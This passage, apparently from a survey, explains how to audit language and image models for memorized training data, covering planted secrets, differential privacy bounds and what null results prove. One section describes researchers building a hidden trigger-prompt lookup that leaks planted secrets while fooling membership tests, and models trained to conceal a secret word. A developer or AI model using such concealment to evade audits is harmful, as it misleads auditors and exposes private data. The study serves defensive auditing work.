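
The table puts one or two results from each family of models side by side.

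| Target and study | What counts as a success | Result and total | Access | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face classifier, Ho and colleagues | A judge model says the picture shows the right person | 28% of reconstructions | Weights | Face generator trained on public photographs |
| Small classifier, Haim and colleagues | A candidate closely matches a training image | Dozens of 500 training images, from 100,000 candidates | Weights | Range of pixel values |
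| Language model OLMo 2 32B, Cooper and colleagues | The exact next 50 tokens have a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% of 10,000 passages | Token probabilities | The preceding 50 tokens |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Nasr and colleagues | Pixel distance of at most 0.15 | 94 images from 350,000 captions | Queries | Captions of the most duplicated images |
| VAR-d30, Kowalczuk and colleagues | SSCD score of at least 0.75 | 698 of 5,000 selected images | Token probabilities | The beginning of each image |

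The face classifier has the highest success rate, but an attack on it only has to produce a likeness to count as a success, whereas an attack on Stable Diffusion has to produce a near-copy of a particular image. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the classifier as the leakier model.

The totals used to calculate success rates differ just as much. The 698 images extracted from VAR-d30 are 14% of the candidates but about 0.05% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. The 94 images from Stable Diffusion are 0.03% of the captions tried and 0.00006% of the training set. Neither study tested all training images equally thoroughly, so the smaller percentages don't measure total memorization either.

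An attack can even score 100% when it has failed. Wen and colleagues paired reconstructions with their nearest training images, and the early face attack by Fredrikson and colleagues matched 100% of a set of 1,000 photographs. The average structural similarity was only 0.014, where 1 means identical.

Wen and colleagues propose that every attack produce exactly as many reconstructions as there are training examples, and select them without using those examples. This rule would stop researchers from generating huge numbers of pictures and keeping only the best matches. Haim and colleagues used the training images to pick their successes, so their results would not qualify. The rule would make image reconstruction studies easier to compare with each other, but a likeness of a training image would still not be equivalent to a reproduced passage of text.

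### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons are much more reliable when one study uses the same training data, number of attempts and definition of success for every model. Nasr and colleagues compared diffusion models with GANs, an older kind of generator that turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass. They generated about a million pictures from each of seven models trained on CIFAR-10 and applied the same test for copies. The two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, while the five GANs each reproduced between 49 and 150. The diffusion model with 301 and the GAN with 150 had the same FID, a measure of picture quality, so picture quality does not explain the gap between them. However, these counts come from particular trained models, and the same kind of model trained again might reproduce more or fewer images.

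A fair comparison also requires the same number of models. The 1,280 CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier came from 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of the data. Together, the 16 models generated as many images as each single model in the GAN comparison. Sharma and Martiniani warn that models trained on different data can each memorize different images, which raises the combined count.

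In one set of experiments, Majhi and Bagchi varied only the amount of training data. They trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 for the same number of steps and generated 500 pictures from each model. With 200 training images, 401 of the 500 pictures were copies. With 500 training images, 103 were copies, and with 2,000 or more there were none. Finding no copies among 500 pictures does not contradict the hundreds that Nasr and colleagues found among a million.

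Using the same test on different architectures does not guarantee a fair comparison. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied a simple loss-based membership test to autoregressive and diffusion models. It detected training images in the autoregressive models but did no better than chance on the diffusion models. But a diffusion model's loss depends on how much noise the tester adds, and Nasr and colleagues found that membership tests work well only within a certain range of noise levels. The simple test did not adjust for this, so it may have been less sensitive to memorization in diffusion models.

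## What do planted secrets and privacy guarantees add?

A test that finds no memorized content may be too weak to detect it. An auditor can check by planting secrets, which means adding made-up random strings to the training data, training the model, and then trying to recover them. If a method recovers 30 of 100 planted secrets, its success rate is 30%, at least for secrets of that kind. Planted secrets can also test a developer's claim to have trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a model.

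### Measuring partial recovery

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. The model completed the number correctly when given the sentence up to "078-".

An auditor may also want to detect a secret that has left a trace in the model but doesn't come out. For this, Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure called exposure:

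$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of possible values for the secret, and the rank is the secret's position when the auditor sorts those values from most to least probable under the model. Each extra point of exposure halves the rank. A secret the model has never seen has a median exposure of 1, since it is equally likely to be in either half of the list.

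In one experiment, researchers planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data. The model ranked this number first among a billion candidates, which gives the maximum exposure of about 30. It was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit. But greedy decoding would have missed it, because the model's most likely first digit was 0. High exposure therefore shows that the model holds information about a secret, but not that a user would see it.

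The number of copies needed for a model to memorize a planted secret varies widely between models. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a number planted four times. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which ranks it in the top 0.1% of candidates but far from first. An auditor therefore can't apply a sensitivity figure from one model to another.

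### Why planted secrets may mislead

Results also vary within a single model. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. They planted 64 records whose answers contained a customer's name and a four-digit code, which gives a maximum exposure of 13.29. The median exposure depended heavily on how they planted the codes:

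| What the researchers varied | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| Code hidden in the question, 16 copies | 13.29 |
| Code visible in the question, 64 copies | below 1.2 |
| 4 copies, all planted codes repeated equally often | 3.36 |
| 4 copies, alongside codes repeated more often | 13.29 |
| 8 copies early in training, constant learning rate | 3.68 |
| 8 copies late in training, constant learning rate | 13.29 |
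| 8 copies early in training, falling learning rate | 8.76 |
| 8 copies late in training, falling learning rate | 1.32 |

When the code was visible in the question, the model could answer correctly by copying it, so training did little to make it associate the code with the customer. When the researchers later put a different code in the question, the model copied that one every time. The learning rate sets how much each example changes the weights, so if it falls during training, copies that appear late have less effect.

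Planted secrets should therefore resemble the real ones in their position, timing and number of copies. If a hospital's training records always show the patient's phone number in both the question and the answer, an audit that plants numbers only in the answers would probably exaggerate the risk.

The type of planted text also affects how well an audit works. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron. For each type of text, they planted 3,000 examples and held out another 3,000 as controls. Unusual text tends to stand out, but text that is too unusual can be hard for a model to learn. Strings of completely random tokens were harder to detect than unusual text written by a language model, unless there were 30 copies of each. Moderately unusual text worked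 best for reconstruction. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) adds that a model may memorize very unusual text but rarely reproduce it in normal use. It recommends secrets with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending.

A dishonest developer could also look for the planted secrets and remove them before training. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested how easily planted random DNA sequences could be detected. Their length gave them away, because they had 64 letters and the real sequences had 256, but their other features did not distinguish them from real DNA.

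Even a well-designed set of planted secrets measures only the risk to those secrets. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose scoring every real training example. During training, they measure how much each example's gradient, the change it would make to the weights, stands out from the others. They prove that these scores put an upper limit on how much the finished model can reveal about whether the example was in the training data. To save computation, the practical version compares each example only with others in the same training batch, so its scores are estimates. A high score shows only that an example could leak, so an auditor would still need an extraction test to show that it does.

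### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving stronger guarantees. At ε = 1, adding or removing a patient's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as probable. At ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times. A second number, δ, often around 0.00001, allows for rare exceptions.

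The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update of the weights. Nothing an attacker does with the finished model can weaken the privacy guarantee, so it holds against every attack, including future ones. DP-SGD usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The guarantee doesn't stop a model from learning general facts, such as the relation between genes and warfarin dose, that it would learn without any one patient's data. It also weakens when a record is repeated. The guarantee for $k$ copies together is roughly $k\varepsilon$, so ten copies at ε = 1 have only the protection of one copy at ε = 10. A newspaper article reprinted on hundreds of websites therefore gets almost no protection.

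Che and colleagues prove that if δ is zero, one record can raise any score between 0 and 1 by at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. This limits memorization, defined as the difference an example makes. The limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1, but at ε = 4 it is 0.96, which permits almost complete memorization.

Actual memorization can be far lower. Che and colleagues planted secrets in the fine-tuning data for Pythia-410m, a small open language model, and measured how much better the model predicted the secrets when the data included them.

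| Copies of each secret | Memorization without differential privacy | Memorization with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | at most 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.035 | at most 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.178 | at most 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.552 | at most 0.006 |

The right-hand column covers seven values of ε from 0.05 to 16. At ε = 16, the definition allows a result to become nearly 9 million times as probable, which is a very weak guarantee, yet there was no measurable memorization. The noise evidently protected these secrets much better than the worst-case bound guarantees. Secrets with a single copy showed almost no memorization even without the noise.

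### An attacker who knows every record but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied an attacker who has the model's weights, the training method and every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct the missing record. This is an unrealistic amount of knowledge, but a defense that works against this attacker also works against anyone who knows less.

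Their attacker trains thousands of substitute models, each on the known records plus a different stand-in image. The attacker then trains another network to work out the stand-in image from a substitute's weights, and applies that network to the target model. This recovered recognizable training images from small classifiers. The attack worked almost as well with the classifiers' outputs instead of their weights, but it failed if the attacker didn't know the target model's initial weights.

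Differential privacy stopped the attack on handwritten digits even at large values of ε, with negligible loss of accuracy. At small values, the attack produced realistic but completely wrong digits, which an attacker could easily have mistaken for successes.

Balle and colleagues also prove a limit on every reconstruction attack. Let κ (kappa) be the baseline, here the success rate of the best guess without the model. If δ is zero, then

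$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}]\le\kappa\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 8, an attacker with one guess at a random ten-digit phone number (κ = 1 in 10 billion) has at most about a 1 in 3.4 million chance of being right. So even a weak guarantee can protect detailed records such as images, which are very hard to guess. But for a yes-or-no diagnosis with a baseline of 50%, the formula guarantees no protection even at ε = 1, because the limit exceeds 100%.

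The baseline has to account for everything the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows the first seven digits of the phone number, the baseline is one in a thousand, and at ε = 8 the formula again guarantees no protection.

### Testing the guarantee with one training run

The proof behind differential privacy gives an upper limit on ε, but that limit holds only if the developer implemented the method correctly. An audit can provide a lower limit. If a developer claims ε = 4 and an audit shows that ε is at least 5, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

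Traditional audits need hundreds of training runs, with and without a particular record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, test many planted examples in one run instead:

1. The auditor prepares a set of examples and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives every example a score, such as one based on the model's loss. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring examples were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can skip the uncertain ones in between.
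4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If δ is zero, each guess is correct with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

At ε = 1, this is 73.1%, so an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should expect no more than 731 to be correct, and more than 770 would be very unlikely. If 800 are correct, the auditor can reject the claim that ε = 1 and conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.16.

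Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier whose ε was proven to be at most 4 and found that ε was at least 1.8. The true value could be anywhere between the two, so the audit didn't show that the model leaked less than the proof allowed. For a model trained without differential privacy, this kind of audit gives only a lower limit, so a low result doesn't guarantee safety.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Steinke and colleagues reduce each score to a guess of "included" or "left out", which discards information. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. On a model with a proven limit of 8, its lower limit was about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the original method and 4.7 for an intermediate one. But the auditor has to see every noisy update during training, and the calculation assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

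*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that planted examples designed by optimization also raise the lower limits, although the gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) finds that the original method's lower limits are valid, but that for some training methods they seem never to reach the true value.

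### How hard a secret must be to guess

An auditor can also test a privacy claim by extracting planted secrets, but only if the secrets are hard enough to guess. Che and colleagues extend the limit on reconstruction to an auditor who can send any number of prompts and then submit a list of $m$ candidate answers. They also show that the limit can't be tightened in general, because some differentially private methods leak exactly as much as it allows. An auditor can therefore extract a secret even when the privacy guarantee holds.

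They measure how hard a secret is to guess by its min-entropy, $H$, in bits. The most likely value of the secret has a probability of $2^{-H}$, so $m$ guesses succeed with a probability of at most $m\,2^{-H}$. Multiplying this by $e^{\varepsilon}$ gives a limit on extraction. To keep the limit at or below a chosen success rate τ (tau) of no more than 50%, the min-entropy must be at least

$$H^*=\varepsilon\log_2 e+\log_2\frac{m}{\tau}$$

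where $\log_2 e$ is about 1.443. For ε = 4, one guess ($m=1$) and a success rate of 10% ($\tau=0.1$), this gives

$$H^*=4\times1.443+\log_2 10\approx5.77+3.32=9.09\text{ bits}$$

The most likely value must therefore have a probability of no more than about 1 in 546. A random four-digit code, with 13.3 bits of entropy, meets this requirement, but a random birthday, with only 8.5 bits, does not.

Che and colleagues tested this threshold on Pythia-410m, fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 4. They generated the secrets with the original model, so they would look like ordinary text, and calculated how likely the best guess was for each. For secrets below 9.09 bits, guessing with the original model, which had never seen them, reproduced 32.1%. Above the threshold, it reproduced none of 39, though with so few secrets the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. In a second set, the figures were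 46.7% and none of 58.

The experiment extracted no secrets from the fine-tuned model itself, either above or below the threshold. It therefore shows how easily guessing can be mistaken for extraction, but it is a weak test of the limit on extraction.

It also exposed a common mistake in choosing secrets. Auditors often judge a secret by how improbable its own text is, but the threshold depends on the most likely alternative. If half of all patients have the surname Smith, a guesser who always says "Smith" will be right half the time, however rare the other surnames are. In the two sets, judging secrets by their own probability wrongly put 198 of 360 above the threshold, on the safe side.

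### When a recovered secret refutes a privacy claim

A recovered secret refutes a claim of differential privacy only if the recovery would be very unlikely if the claim were true. The table applies the limit to a claim of ε = 4, ignoring δ. Each row assumes the auditor tests one random secret.

| Secret | Copies | Guesses | Highest chance of recovery if the claim is true | What a recovery shows |
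|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit number | 1 | 1 | 1 in 183 million | The claim is false |
| Four-digit code | 1 | 1 | 0.55% | The claim is probably false |
| Four-digit code | 2 | 1 | 30% | Nothing about the claim |
| Four-digit code | 1 | 100 | 55% | Nothing about the claim |
| Birthday | 1 | 1 | 15% | Nothing about the claim |

The number of secrets also matters. If the auditor plants 1,000 different four-digit codes, five or six recoveries would be consistent with the claim, so reporting only one success would be misleading. An easily guessed secret can still refute a claim if the success rate is high enough. Che and colleagues write that a planted secret below the threshold "audits nothing", but that threshold of 9.09 bits applies to a success rate of 10%. An audit that recovers 40% of many planted birthdays, well above the 15% limit, can refute the claim. The auditor should compare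 the limit with the lower end of a confidence interval, since the observed rate may be high by chance.

In a simulation at ε = 1, Che and colleagues used four guesses to extract an easily guessed secret from a provably private method 41% of the time. Guessing alone would have succeeded 35.5% of the time, and the privacy guarantee allowed up to 76%. An auditor who reported the 41% without the baseline would have wrongly accused the developer of violating the guarantee.

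## What does a failed reconstruction prove?

An audit that recovers nothing proves only that its search failed. Either the model hasn't memorized the content or the search was too weak to find it. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know the audit's sensitivity, which is how often the same search recovers content the model has memorized.

### Why a search can miss memorized content

An inversion search can get stuck at a poor solution or start from an unsuitable prior. In tests by Ho and colleagues, training the image generator on works of art instead of photographs cut the judge's success rate against the same face recognizer from 34% to under 2%.

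With language models, reconstruction often fails because the test makes too few attempts or checks too narrowly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) made ten attempts per prompt and searched the whole training text for copied runs of at least 50 tokens. At least one attempt contained such a run for 21–36% of prompts taken from the openings of training passages, and for 3–7% of generic prompts. Most of the long runs that followed the openings came from other documents, so a test that looked only for the expected continuation would have counted them as failures.

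Small changes to the prompt or the model can also affect how much an attack extracts. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) found that removing random tokens from the prompt severely reduced extraction. It also found that pooling the results from several saved versions of the same model yielded 1.5 times as much as any single version. Failing to extract data from a company's latest model therefore doesn't rule out extracting it from older versions that people can still use.

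A reconstruction may fail because the matching rule is too strict. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a test in which the model reproduced none of 145 passages exactly in eight attempts at each, but for 54% of them the output shared at least half its tokens with the true text. Sharing half the tokens is weak evidence of memorization, since ordinary prose is partly predictable, and only 2% of the passages reached 80% overlap. The exact test may have missed a few memorized passages, but not half of the 145.

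A reconstruction can fail because the auditor has too little access. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* notes that the software around a chatbot can filter out text that the model has memorized. An auditor who can use only the chatbot can't tell a filtered passage from one the model never memorized. Without access to token probabilities, an auditor making 100,000 attempts per passage would have missed about four fifths of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*.

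Finally, the content may come out only after a prompt that nobody tried. Cooper and colleagues point out in their 2025 study of books that every prompt limits the search to part of what a model can generate, so extraction undercounts memorization.

### How far a null result should change an estimate

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has memorized a certain document. The audit finds 40% of memorized documents and never produces false hits. Among 1,000 such cases, the model has memorized the document in 300, of which the audit finds 120 and misses 180. It also finds nothing in the other 700 cases, for a total of 880 null results. The model has memorized the document in 180 of those 880, so a null result lowers the probability of memorization from 30% to about 20%.

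In general, if $\pi$ is the estimate before the audit and $s$ is the sensitivity, the chance of memorization after a null result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

| Estimate before the audit | After a null result, 40% sensitivity | After a null result, 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 20% | 2% |
| 90% | 84% | 31% |

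The last row could describe a famous novel that appears on many websites. Even if a very sensitive audit finds nothing, there is still almost a one in three chance that the model has memorized the novel. A publisher and a developer may disagree about the starting estimate, but if the auditor reports the sensitivity, each can calculate the remaining chance from their own estimate.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues write that failing their test is "not evidence against memorization". This is too strong as a general rule, since the null result in the example lowered the estimate from 30% to 20%. But it is sensible for their test, because they measured how often it produces false hits and not how often it misses memorized text. Without the miss rate, nobody can say how far a null result should lower the estimate.

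Cooper and colleagues explain in their beam-search paper that memorization research tolerates missed cases more readily than false hits. This is sensible when a hit may support an accusation of copying. But a threshold strict enough to rule out false hits also misses more memorized text, so a failed reconstruction is weaker evidence that the model did not memorize the text.

A null result is also uninformative if the test succeeds equally often whether or not the model has memorized the content. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that try to make models produce harmful outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to memorization. Let $q_1$ be the chance of success on each attempt if the model has memorized the content, and $q_0$ the chance if it has not. After $n$ independent failures, the odds of memorization are multiplied by

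$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time when the model has memorized the target ($q_1$) and 10% of the time when it hasn't ($q_0$). A single failure then divides the odds of memorization by nine. If both rates are 90%, a failure doesn't change the odds. This might be the case when an audit tries to reconstruct something easy to guess, such as a patient's nationality.

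When the two rates are close, it takes many failures to change the odds much. In one of Kaur's examples, the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 520 failures in a row multiply the odds by only 0.77. A better method would help more than additional weak attempts.

### What zero successes in many trials can show

An auditor can put an upper limit on a success rate even after seeing no successes. If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit:

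$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated AI evaluation, uses this limit for false alarms and gets 13.9% for 0 out of 20 and 5.4% for 0 out of 54. For large $n$ the limit is about $3/n$, so 1,000 failures give a limit of 0.3%. An auditor needs 299 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) warns against treating an observed zero as proof that the true probability is zero.

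The meaning of the limit depends on what the auditor repeats. If the auditor sends the same prompt 1,000 times, the limit applies to the chance that one attempt with that prompt extracts the content. If the auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen training documents once each, the limit applies to the share of training documents that this test can extract. In a training set of 10 million documents, a limit of 0.3% still allows for about 30,000 extractable ones. Neither limit covers memorized content that the test cannot extract.

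The trials also have to be independent. Repeating a prompt with greedy decoding produces the same output every time, so 1,000 repetitions count as one trial. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* makes a similar point about its eight attempts on each of 145 passages. If all of them failed, counting them as 1,160 independent trials would give a limit of 0.26%, but counting each passage as one trial gives a limit of 2.0%. The paper adds that such an interval doesn't cover other prompts, attackers who adapt their methods, or other kinds of passages.

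### When two audits disagree

Che and colleagues tested how misleading audits can be by planting secrets in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small open language models. After fine-tuning, one special prompt recovered each secret in at least 98% of attempts. Prompting with the words that should have come before the secret never recovered it.

That second test works well on ordinary memorization. When the researchers planted secrets in the usual way, together with their opening words, the test recovered them in 92–100% of attempts. An auditor who measured sensitivity with those secrets would have concluded that the test misses very little. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to content that the model learned in much the same way as the test cases.

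Common membership tests did little better on the shortest secrets, which were one or two tokens long. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best of five tests caught between 8% and 23% of these secrets, depending on the model and the length of the secret, compared with 5% for pure guessing. Each run had only 48 planted secrets, so the true rates could be as high as 18–35%.

Longer secrets were much easier to detect, and at 16 tokens the tests caught 94–98% of them. Once the model has seen the first few tokens of a long secret, it can predict the rest without the special prompt. A membership test measures the probability of every token in the secret, so it can detect that the later tokens are predictable, but a secret of one or two tokens gives it almost nothing to detect.

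LiRA, a stronger membership test, trains comparison models with and without a record and checks which group the target model resembles. It perfectly separated the planted secrets from unseen text at every length, so the weights did contain the information that the weaker tests had failed to detect.

The researchers then built a system that also defeated LiRA, combining an unmodified model with a hidden lookup that returned the secret in response to the special prompt. The prompt recovered the secret every time, but LiRA and a simpler test that uses a reference model both had an AUC of exactly 0.500, which is no better than chance. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random training record above a random unseen one.

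In this system the secret was never in the model's weights, so the model hadn't memorized it. The membership tests gave the right result for the model, but it would have been wrong to apply that result to the whole product. An auditor has to specify whether the audit covers the model or the product.

Che and colleagues also produced the opposite disagreement. They trained a model on four-token secrets so that it learned four equally likely options for each position, one of which was correct. The model gave each correct token a probability of about 25%, far above chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a loss-based test flagged every secret. But the four positions allow $4^4=256$ combinations, and the model's probabilities gave almost no indication of which was correct. With 16 guesses per secret, the researchers recovered 1 of 16 secrets, as expected from random guessing among the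 256 combinations.

A milder form of this disagreement occurs without any special design. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied LiRA to a 140-million-weight language model trained once on each of about 7 million examples. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each. Even the easiest of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data, and users may be unable to obtain a text even when a membership test correctly identifies it.

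### Who could hide content this way

Only someone who controls the training run or how the model is served can hide secrets this way. Che and colleagues give the examples of a malicious trainer, a fine-tuning service and a compromised supply chain. They rule out an outsider who can only add documents to someone else's training data. When the model also trained on the secret in its normal context, the special prompt still worked, but the ordinary tests detected the secret too.

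Fine-tuning made the secrets harder for loss-based tests to detect, but only the hidden lookup made them completely invisible to those tests. The researchers don't know whether ordinary training ever produces the opposite case, in which a model memorizes a secret but assigns the same probability to alternatives.

The same failed reconstruction should therefore reassure a hospital checking its own model for accidental memorization more than a regulator that suspects a developer of hiding something.

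### Would more access help?

White-box access removes some causes of failure. An auditor with the weights can bypass the chatbot's filters and read the probability of every token. But nobody can search the weights directly for a document. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* explains that even the people who build a model generally don't know what it has retained or where in the weights it is. The weights also wouldn't reveal a lookup that runs in separate software.

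Reading a model's internal activity can help after a failed reconstruction. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep a known secret, such as a forbidden word, and gave an auditor tools for reading their internal states. These tools worked better than an audit that used only inputs and outputs, but the signals were sometimes ambiguous. A model that refuses a direct question may not use the secret while composing the refusal, in which case its internal states at that moment contain no trace of it.

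The same paper shows how artificial test cases can exaggerate sensitivity. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained some of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' internal activity towards the secret and made the white-box tools "unrealistically effective" for one type of model. An auditor who measures sensitivity on specially trained models should check for this problem.

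### Would more tests help?

Using several membership tests usually identifies more training examples than using one. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven tests, mostly on image classifiers, and found that they often detect different training examples. Results also varied between runs of the same test. On a scale from 0 (no examples in common) to 1 (identical results), the average overlap between two runs was below 0.4 for every test that involved randomness. For three of the tests, pooling several runs found about five times as many training examples as a single run, with each run's false-positive rate set to 1%.

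Pooling also produced more false positives, so how an auditor should combine the runs depends on the claim. It makes sense to require that every run flags a record before arguing that it was in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that for some tests more than 95% of the records flagged by every run were real training examples, though few records met this requirement. An auditor who wants to argue that a record was not memorized should require that no run flags it.

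A second test adds less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. If two audits each find 40% of memorized documents and their misses are independent, together they find 64%. In the example with a 30% starting estimate, two null results would then leave a 13% chance of memorization, compared with 20% after one. If both audits rely on the document's opening words, they'll probably miss the same documents, and the second will add little.

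Every audit that Che and colleagues evaluated missed at least one of their planted leaks. Together, the audits would have caught the secrets that fine-tuning put into the weights, which LiRA detected, but not the hidden lookup. LiRA also takes a lot of compute, and its perfect score on fine-tuned secrets doesn't carry over to large-scale training. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* used LiRA with 128 comparison models and obtained an AUC below 0.7 for every model trained for one pass over a dataset of the usual size for its number of weights. A null result from LiRA is therefore much weaker evidence about a web page that appeared once among millions in the training data than about a fine-tuned secret.

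### Measuring without an attack

Another option is to avoid attacks altogether. Gradient uniqueness, which Abdelghafar and colleagues proposed in October 2025, scores how much each training example's gradient, $g_j$, stands out from the others at each training step:

$$g_j^{\top}S_j^{-1}g_j,\qquad S_j=\sum_{k\neq j}g_kg_k^{\top}+\lambda I$$

The matrix $S_j$ summarizes the directions in which all the other examples push the weights, and the small constant λ ensures that the matrix has an inverse. The score is high if an example pushes the weights in a direction that few others do.

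The sum of the scores over all the steps limits how much the model can leak about the example. This limit is useful for null results because it would apply to every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Measuring the scores made training the language model GPT-2 only about 12% slower.

The scores predicted extraction well in one experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as one about a squirrel that feeds on moonlight. They gave the model the first 12 tokens of selected sentences. It completed all 20 of the sentences with the highest scores, compared with 5 and 9 in two random selections of 20. The scores predicted extraction less consistently in an experiment with news articles, where the attack recovered 70% of the articles in the highest-scoring group but nearly 90% in the next.

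A low score still doesn't prove that the text is absent. The score's main weakness for an audit is that it can be low for repeated text. If the other examples include $k$ exact copies of a document, its score can't exceed $1/k$ at any step, because the copies all push the model in the same direction. (In the news experiment, even the lowest-scoring of 20 sample articles averaged over 500.) The low score is correct in the sense that removing one copy would hardly change the model. But repetition is a major cause of memorization, so if the training data contained hundreds of copies of a novel, each copy could have a low score and the model could still reproduce the novel word for word. An auditor would have to score all the copies as a group.

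The upper limit is also approximate, because its derivation assumes that gradients roughly follow a bell curve and that the developer used plain gradient descent. Developers usually train large language models with Adam or its variants instead. Unlike differential privacy, the method therefore provides no strict guarantee. It also has to run during training, so an outside auditor can't apply it to a finished model and has to trust the developer's records.

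### What a usable null result states

Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure by its model, decoding method, choice of prompts, score, and rule for accepting a result. A null result applies only to the combination tested. To make that result usable, the auditor also has to report how many attempts the audit made and how it performed on content the model was known to have memorized.

Planted secrets can serve as known positives, but only if the auditor first confirms that the model has memorized them, for instance by comparing it with a control model that never saw them. Otherwise, the audit may fail to recover a secret because the model never memorized it, and the recovery rate would understate the audit's sensitivity. The number of secrets also limits how precisely the auditor can estimate sensitivity. If an audit recovers all of 20 known positives, the auditor can conclude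 with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is at least 86%.

The table shows what a report might contain for an invented audit of a hospital's language model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | Phone numbers of 200 patients, chosen at random from the 10,000 in the training data |
| Measure | All ten digits correct in the generated text |
| Access | Queries to the model without its filters, but no token probabilities |
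| Budget | Five prompts per patient, 200 attempts per prompt |
| Baseline | About a 2% chance of even one lucky match in the whole audit, if the guesser knows the area codes |
| Sensitivity | 60 of 100 planted numbers recovered, all confirmed as memorized and in the same format as the real ones |
| Result | None of the 200 numbers recovered |

The audit recovered no numbers for 200 randomly chosen patients, so the 95% upper limit on the share of numbers it can recover is 1.5%. The audit recovers only 60% of memorized numbers, so the limit on the share that the model has memorized is 1.5% divided by 0.6, or about 2.5%. That is up to 250 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. If the audit's true sensitivity were 50%, which 60 out of 100 doesn't quite rule out, the limit would be 3%, or 300 patients.

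The calculation assumes that the model learned the real numbers in much the same way as the planted ones. The report should therefore also identify who trained the model and who runs it, because either could have hidden numbers from this audit.

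## Can an audit verify that a model has forgotten?

If a patient asks a hospital to delete their record after the hospital has trained a language model on it, deleting the file does not change the model. The hospital could train a new model without the record, but few organizations can afford to do that for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights to try to make the model behave as if the record had never been in its training data.

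The standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the patient's record. When prompted for the patient's blood type, that model would still give the right answer some of the time by chance. Unlearning succeeds when it brings the original model's accuracy to the same level, and accuracy below that level also fails to meet the standard.

A failed reconstruction is even weaker evidence than usual in an audit of forgetting, because the developer has changed the model to make the obvious tests fail. The change may have removed the information or only blocked the usual way of extracting it.

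### Deleting a record or erasing its content

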